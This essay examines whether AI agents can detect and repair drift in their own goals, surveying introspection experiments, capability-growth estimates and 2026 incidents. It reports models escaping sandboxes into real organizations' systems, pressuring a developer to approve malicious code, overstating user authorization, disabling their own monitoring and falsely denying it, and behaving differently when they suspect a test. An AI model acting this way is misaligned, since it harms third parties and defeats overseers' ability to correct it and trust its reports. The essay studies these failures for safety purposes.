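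In another experiment, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the word, the model accepted the word as its own. It apparently compared what it had said with its earlier internal state, and self-correction needs this kind of check. But the check would miss drift that changes an agent's intentions and actions together. For example, if a shop agent has come to think that supplier credit is free, a large order on credit will match its intentions.

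### What sets off the alarm

Later experiments found similar behavior in models with downloadable weights, but cast doubt on what the models were detecting. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. At one injection setting, Qwen also agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to having this feeling, so Lederman and Mahowald concluded that it was detecting something real. They compare this to a theory of human introspection in which people sense that something is off and then make up an explanation.

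In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. They may have been reacting to anything unusual. A shop agent that detected changes this way might react to a bizarre customer email much as it would to a change in its own goals. The developer would have a reason to investigate but wouldn't know which of the two had caused the reaction.

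Detection rates also depend heavily on the model's training and on the wording of the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares Gemma 3 27B before and after the training stage that turns it into an assistant. Before that stage, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers disabled its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, which hid much of its ability to detect injections.

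Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar improvement by changing only the prompt. They injected a concept into an early part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model whether there had been one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never said yes to a plain question. After it read a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, its probability of saying yes was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

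| Model and condition | Reports a change after an injection | Reports a change without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, and names it | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, best injection point (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best injection point (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | About 40% | 42.3% |
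| Gemma 3 27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, after reading the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

Rare false alarms would matter to an agent that checks itself often. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose a shop agent checks itself 1,000 times, and its goals have changed in five of those checks. If it detects 20% of changes and has a 3% false alarm rate, it will raise about one true alarm and 30 false ones.

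Frequent checks help when a change persists, but less than they would if misses were independent. Ten independent checks, each with a 20% chance of noticing the change, would catch it 89% of the time. But an agent that misses a particular kind of drift once may well keep missing it. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 failed to notice some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others, and for more than half of 500 concepts, Gemma 3 27B detected the concept less than a third of the time.

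Smaller models may be unable to report such changes, even when their internal activity contains evidence of them. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) whether anything had altered their computation. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models scored 0.5007 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Yet a simple classifier given the internal activity of two of the models identified altered runs with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence after an alteration. A developer with access to a model's internal activity might therefore catch a change that the model doesn't report.

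Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy." He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The best candidates for real introspection are proprietary models, which only their owners can test this way.

An injected concept is also easier to notice than drift in at least one respect, because it appears suddenly and has nothing to do with the conversation. Drift may build up through hundreds of small changes that each make sense at the time. A mechanism that detects unusual activity is least likely to detect a changed goal once that goal has become normal for the model.

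### Wanting to undo a change

An agent that notices a change may prefer its new goal. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) studied whether more capable models are more willing to revise their priorities. It describes an agent's plans as a stack, with its overall goal at the top and its current task at the bottom. A shop agent's stack might be "earn $1 million and stop", then "sell lamps", then "advertise to students". If the advertisements fail, a good planner checks whether it would still choose to advertise to students, or to sell lamps, given what it knows now.

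Under a proposed rule called *counterfactual priority change*, an agent should reconsider part of its plan if planning again from that point, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that follows this rule wastes little time on failing plans. But if the rule applies at every level, the agent will also reconsider its overall goal. If it would reject that goal on inspection, it can behave well only as long as it never inspects the goal, so better planning would make it less safe.

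Lucassen and colleagues tested for stepping back by giving GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations without easy factors and telling them to try factoring first. The models had to abandon factoring and use the quadratic formula. The researchers interrupted the written solutions at intervals and asked the models whether it was time to switch. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

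In a second experiment, four models had to find the best of three slot machines. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the three versions of GPT-4 did not rank in a consistent order, and none reliably settled on the best machine.

In a third experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. The researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring a first card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

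Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models both step back more and have more unstable preferences. But GPT-4's preferences were more consistent to begin with, and were unstable only in the sense that GPT-4 was more willing to change them once it saw a conflict. The researchers themselves say that the smaller number of cycles is hard to interpret. The card and equation experiments also compared only two models, both from OpenAI and now old.

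An agent that readily removes conflicts between its goals could either repair a limit or destroy it. Suppose a shop agent still has the rule "stop at $1 million" but has picked up a habit of pursuing every sale. It can resolve the conflict by dropping either the habit or the rule. The Dominion experiment measured whether the models favored removing a cycle in their preferences, but not which preference they would give up. A preference between playing cards is also probably easier to abandon than a goal that training has rewarded thousands of times.

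Evidence suggests that some models act to preserve the values they got from training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes considers, unprompted, how its actions could shape its later training. A motive to preserve current values would protect a drifted goal as readily as the original one.

### Noticing without resisting

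Detecting a disturbance doesn't necessarily help a model overcome it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts. The best one detected 95.5% of concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. They then tested five of the models on 150 factual questions while injecting patterns that pushed them toward a particular wrong answer. All five gave that wrong answer more often than before the detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

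Part of the increase occurred because strong injections often made the original models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the newly trained models stayed fluent. But the training itself also raised one model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without any injection. A developer who trains a shop agent to notice drift should therefore check that the training hasn't changed its other goals.

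McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to unprompted repair in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while continuously steering their activations toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 for relevance, and the second scored 75.

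Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its rate rose to 14.8%. The model restarted much more often, but still only about half of the restarts improved the answer. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also led to more attempts, but they were no more likely to succeed.

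McKenzie and colleagues also gave the off-topic text to a copy of Llama 3.3 70B without the injection, as if that copy had written it. The undisturbed copy tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of trials and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts, repairing 7% to 13% of the answers overall. The disturbed model tried in only 2% to 3% of trials and succeeded in about half of those attempts, repairing 1% to 1.5% overall. The disturbance therefore damaged the model's ability to recover from it. This supports having a frozen copy of the shop agent review the current one's work, though even the undisturbed copy left most of the bad answers uncorrected.

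### Correcting an answer on request

Models do better when somebody asks them to correct a particular kind of fault. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) told models to avoid harmful outputs such as stereotypes and discrimination. They found that this ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and with training on human feedback. They suggested that models of this size could follow instructions and had learned what terms like "discrimination" mean.

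That threshold is now mainly of historical interest because *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports moral self-correction in models below it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions how deep the ability goes, finding that the models it studies are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback while correcting themselves.

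Repeatedly asking a model to reconsider also has limits. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that over repeated rounds a model becomes less uncertain and its performance levels off. The answer it settles on may still be wrong. If a shop agent misreads its budget, for example, asking it ten times to reconsider might only make it more certain of the misreading.

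Experiments on whether models can correct ordinary errors without outside feedback have had mixed results. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover, within a single answer, from errors that researchers plant in their reasoning. It also cites an earlier finding that models often did worse after a separate round of criticism and revision. According to *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), self-criticism is still brittle and works mostly in large models that already reason well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on the task, since some tasks have explicit requirements that a model can check its answer against. That again favors limits on amounts over limits such as "run one shop".

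*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses a stricter test on small models, giving them access to an oracle, a source of correct information. A model that can't correct itself with that help won't manage without it, but one that can may still fail on its own. For the same reason, success on request is weak evidence that an agent would repair its goals unprompted.

Suppose the developer asks a shop agent to check whether last month's spending stayed under $100,000. From the request, the agent learns that something may be wrong, where to look, and that the developer wants it fixed. Without the request, the agent has to think of checking and choose to do it. The experiments give a rough idea of how much prompting matters. Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time when told to look for them and in two of 50 trials when it wasn't. Llama 3.3 70B repaired its answers about four times as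 often when told to watch for distractions.

Another difference is whether the model still has a correct standard to check against. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can check its answer against the rules of arithmetic, which the mistake didn't change. An agent that judges its budget by a drifted reading of "spending" has no such standard. If it does find the fault, writing a better answer isn't enough to repair it. The agent has to correct its notes, stop any helpers that follow the faulty rule, and perhaps ask the developer to retrain it. None of these experiments tested whether a model would do that.

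### Whether reflection keeps pace

These results suggest that reflective abilities develop in stages. The ability to describe one's own habits comes early, since even a model with 9 billion parameters had it. This fits the theoretical argument that some reflection comes before great power. The ability to detect a change came later and was still unreliable in 2025 and 2026, and models repaired changes unprompted even more rarely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that models know their own capabilities only partially, detect errors unreliably, and modify themselves only in shallow ways, with gains that stop after a few rounds.

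It is less clear whether reflection improves with general capability. In Lindsey's tests, the two most capable Claude models did best, but capability made little difference among the others. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), accuracy at comparing the strength of injections rose from about 85% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to about 95% in the largest. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the performance of models trained to introspect generally falls as they get larger, perhaps because a small signal is harder to pick out in a larger network. McKenzie and colleagues found the most unprompted recovery in their largest model, but couldn't separate the effect of size from differences in design and training.

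The abilities most needed for self-correction seem to lag behind general capability. There is no common scale for comparing the two, but Opus 4.1 could write software and use tools but missed about four out of five injected concepts, even under favorable conditions. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, since most of these experiments used older or smaller models.

The order in which the abilities appear is also a concern. An agent that can describe its current goal but can't tell that the goal has drifted could defend it, and wouldn't know to correct it.

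Developers can influence that order to some extent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding one small trained component to a model raised its detection rate by 75 percentage points without significantly more false alarms. A developer could therefore improve an agent's detection of changes before making the agent more powerful. However, some methods of improving detection harm other abilities. When Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13%. They could recover part of the loss by weakening the adjustment slightly, but commercial developers are unlikely to accept a loss like that for an ability that doesn't yet help an agent resist the changes it detects.

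## What frontier releases of 2025 and 2026 show

AI companies released new frontier models every few weeks in 2026, so the release records show roughly how fast capability grew and how fast people fixed faults. The picture is rough because each model differed from the last in several ways at once, and the developers published most of the measurements themselves. But the models were much more capable than most of those in the laboratory studies of drift, and some overstepped their limits in ways that affected real people.

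### How smooth progress has been

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks progress by *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

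The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest estimate is about 110 days, though METR has changed its tasks since the earlier estimates. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models at a much larger scale than GPT-4.

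METR's trend is more reliable than its individual estimates. ErnestScribbler's 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current pace. An error that affected all models equally wouldn't create a false jump between models, but it could mislead a developer checking whether a model had passed a particular level.

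The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points was about four months' worth of progress. Within days, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, which looks more like fast progress across the industry than a leap by one company.

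Progress has been less even across kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the same METR update. In one, models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking one's own goals for drift is probably more like these tasks than like coding, because no program can mark the answer. If so, current training methods make power likely to arrive before reflective capacity, as the objection from capability jumps warns.

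Companies give different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

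METR studied the same question at Anthropic. Capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In the simple model of drift and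 repair, if growth has doubled in speed, repair has to double too for an agent to stay as safe as before.

### What would count as a jump

Whether a gain counts as a capability jump depends partly on how long repair takes, so a capability chart alone can't identify one. But it can show how much preparation time people have lost. If a model is seven months ahead of trend, they have seven fewer months to prepare for it than they expected.

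Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best candidate so far for a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at *finding* flaws, so even these two closely related skills may not have jumped together. Companies using it reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

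Much of the gain appeared between two versions of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in these skills, but the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Some outsiders thought the claims of a leap were exaggerated because they had seen results from the early version. A developer who tests a model partway through training could similarly misjudge how restrained the finished model will be.

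Others saw the model as part of a fast trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that it fit the trend, given its larger size and the time since the last model, but that it crossed a threshold at which such skills become frightening. Consistent with that threshold, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model in the comparison had ever completed it.

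Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to calling leaps in AI capability big or small, because no scale of capability has equal units. Five points near the top of an index may represent more or less improvement than five points near the bottom. An alternative is to measure a leap by how long other developers take to match the model, which only requires ranking the models. But this is known only after they catch up, which is too late to help anyone prepare.

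Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk is low, but it lists as one limitation of this argument that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

### One measure of restraint across releases

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. It limits an agent's scope, much as "run one shop" does, so an agent's behavior when it reaches those limits is evidence about its restraint. That behavior doesn't show whether the agent stops once it has achieved enough.

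*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether Claude models will leave a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that the test covers 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never permit the model to leave. The researchers distinguish between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification.

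The table shows the last two measures for four releases. Mythos 5 and its successors have fewer safeguards than the versions of the same models that Anthropic sells to the public as Fable. The figures for all use of outside credentials or files come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and those for unjustified use come from the DoNews report. Anthropic's range of 0.6% to 1.6% covers Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models together.

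| Model | Release in 2026 | Used credentials or files from outside | Used outside resources without justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | – | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Misuse fell steeply as capability rose, which counts against a simple rule that more powerful models are worse at staying within their limits. Nearly all of the drop came between June and late September. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to be meaningful, even with 1,700 scenarios per model.

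The newest models still went outside their limits, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A shop agent that behaved this way would often open an unauthorized line of credit but seldom spend from it. Its developer would be relieved that it spent little but would still want to know why it kept applying for credit.

Anthropic hasn't fully worked out why the newer models do better. Its researchers think that examples of good behavior and training environments with explicit boundaries may have helped. This uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether the improvement will last through the next large gain in capability.

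Restraint didn't improve on every measure with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, released in July. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced a model with the best scores to date on the company's main behavioral test and a much lower tendency to act outside its boundaries.

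A model that oversteps less often may not be less dangerous, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. According to a summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 4a*, Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk.

### Who found the faults

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests.

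An outside partner had built the tests for those models. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. The models were therefore not simply defying a limit, because their representation of where the task ended no longer matched the real environment. A shop agent could similarly spend real money because it still treated its work as a trial run.

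*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further cases of similar severity. AI helped to find faults by reading the records of other runs rather than by monitoring itself. This resembles having a frozen copy of a shop agent review the current agent's work.

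AISI found a different problem with Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In one run, it pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic's monitoring found milder faults in Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around a safety check or a broken permission system, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. But a shop agent could lose its limit in the same two ways, by reading its permissions too generously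 or by handing the work to a helper without limits. An outside tester also caught Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it in September.

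Two later cases are the most troubling for self-correction. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems used to monitor them, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the motive, people take longer to correct an agent that weakens its monitoring, and they can't rely on its self-reports if it falsely denies what it did.

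The companies and AISI describe discovering these cases through transcript searches, monitoring and outside testing. This suggests that developers in 2026 couldn't rely on models to correct themselves. Some models may have noticed a fault and stopped, but a model that corrected itself early would leave little to report.

### How long repair took

The January fault went unnoticed for about seven months. Time horizons nearly quadruple in that time at METR's current rate. Anthropic announced at least three stronger models before it found the fault. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 rated the risk from misalignment as very low. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties." The first three incidents became public six days later, and in August Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low.

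Repair was faster once people knew about the problem. Opus 5.5 came out 54 days after the July 30 disclosure and 105 days after Mythos 5. The second interval is almost exactly how long METR's time horizon takes to double. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in one skill, its lead was about twice as long as Anthropic took to reduce overstepping. By that measure it was a capability jump, although a lead of three months, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, would make it a borderline case.

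This repair happened in later models. It is less clear how much can be done for an agent already at work, but changes outside the model helped a great deal and didn't require retraining. When Anthropic's researchers described the sandbox in the instructions and told the models to stop and report if they lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. They also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and added a system that checks commands before they run. With all three measures in place, unjustified use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. It therefore seems that the software around a model can matter more than the model itself even in much stronger systems than those tested in the laboratory. However, the researchers used Siren to tune the command checker, so it may do less well on new kinds of temptation.

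Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes repairs to training as well. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning while it built a classifier to monitor the training environments. It modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Most of the paused training has resumed, but people must first review some high-risk environments by hand, and that review won't speed up just because the models improve faster.

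Anthropic also widened its tests to include scenarios based on real incidents. Christiano hoped developers would learn from failures in this way while the damage is still small. But passing these tests shows only that a model avoids the known faults. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about the biological tests of Mythos 5.2. He sees modest improvement from model to model and isn't convinced that the tests would reveal a step change in advance.

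### When a model suspects a test

The figures on overstepping are weaker evidence if the models behave well because they suspect they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognize evaluations.

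AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test *and* lets this influence a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction.

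A rough calculation gives a sense of how much it could matter. Suppose that a model never oversteps when it suspects a test and oversteps at a rate u when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of scenarios, the rate that testers observe is

r = (1 − a) × u.

For Mythos 5.2, r is 3.1%. If a is 43%, u is about 5.4%, far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If a is 96%, u is about 78%. For awareness alone to explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, a would have to be about 92%, even if a were zero for Mythos 5.

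By Anthropic's figure, test awareness could therefore explain less than half of the improvement, while by AISI's it could explain all of it. The true share is probably much closer to what Anthropic's figure implies, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that thought. The percentages also come from different tests, and nobody has shown that awareness is equally common in Siren. Still, overstepping fell as awareness rose, and the published rates don't show how much of the fall was due to awareness.

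Records of ordinary use partly avoid this problem because the model has less reason to suspect a test, so the rate of less than 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 is encouraging. But that rate includes only the faults that monitoring caught, and Anthropic found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 cases in every 100 million completions.

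### Attempts to buy time

A developer that can't repair faults faster can try to slow the growth of capability. Anthropic did something similar in April when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so they could secure their software first. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve alignment and security. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

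One company's delay in one kind of work probably has little effect on the pace of AI. If every developer stopped making progress for six weeks, time horizons would end up about 23% shorter than METR's trend predicts, and one company's delay would do much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

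The delay may still be more useful than that for repair. Six weeks is most of the 54 days between Anthropic's July disclosure and the release of Opus 5.5, so the delay could allow nearly a full round of finding and fixing faults. This depends on whether staff spend the time on repair and know how to look for the faults.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Without the wait, a model with a hidden fault could start helping to build its successor immediately. Two weeks might be long enough for monitoring to catch faults like those in Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic took seven months to find the January case.
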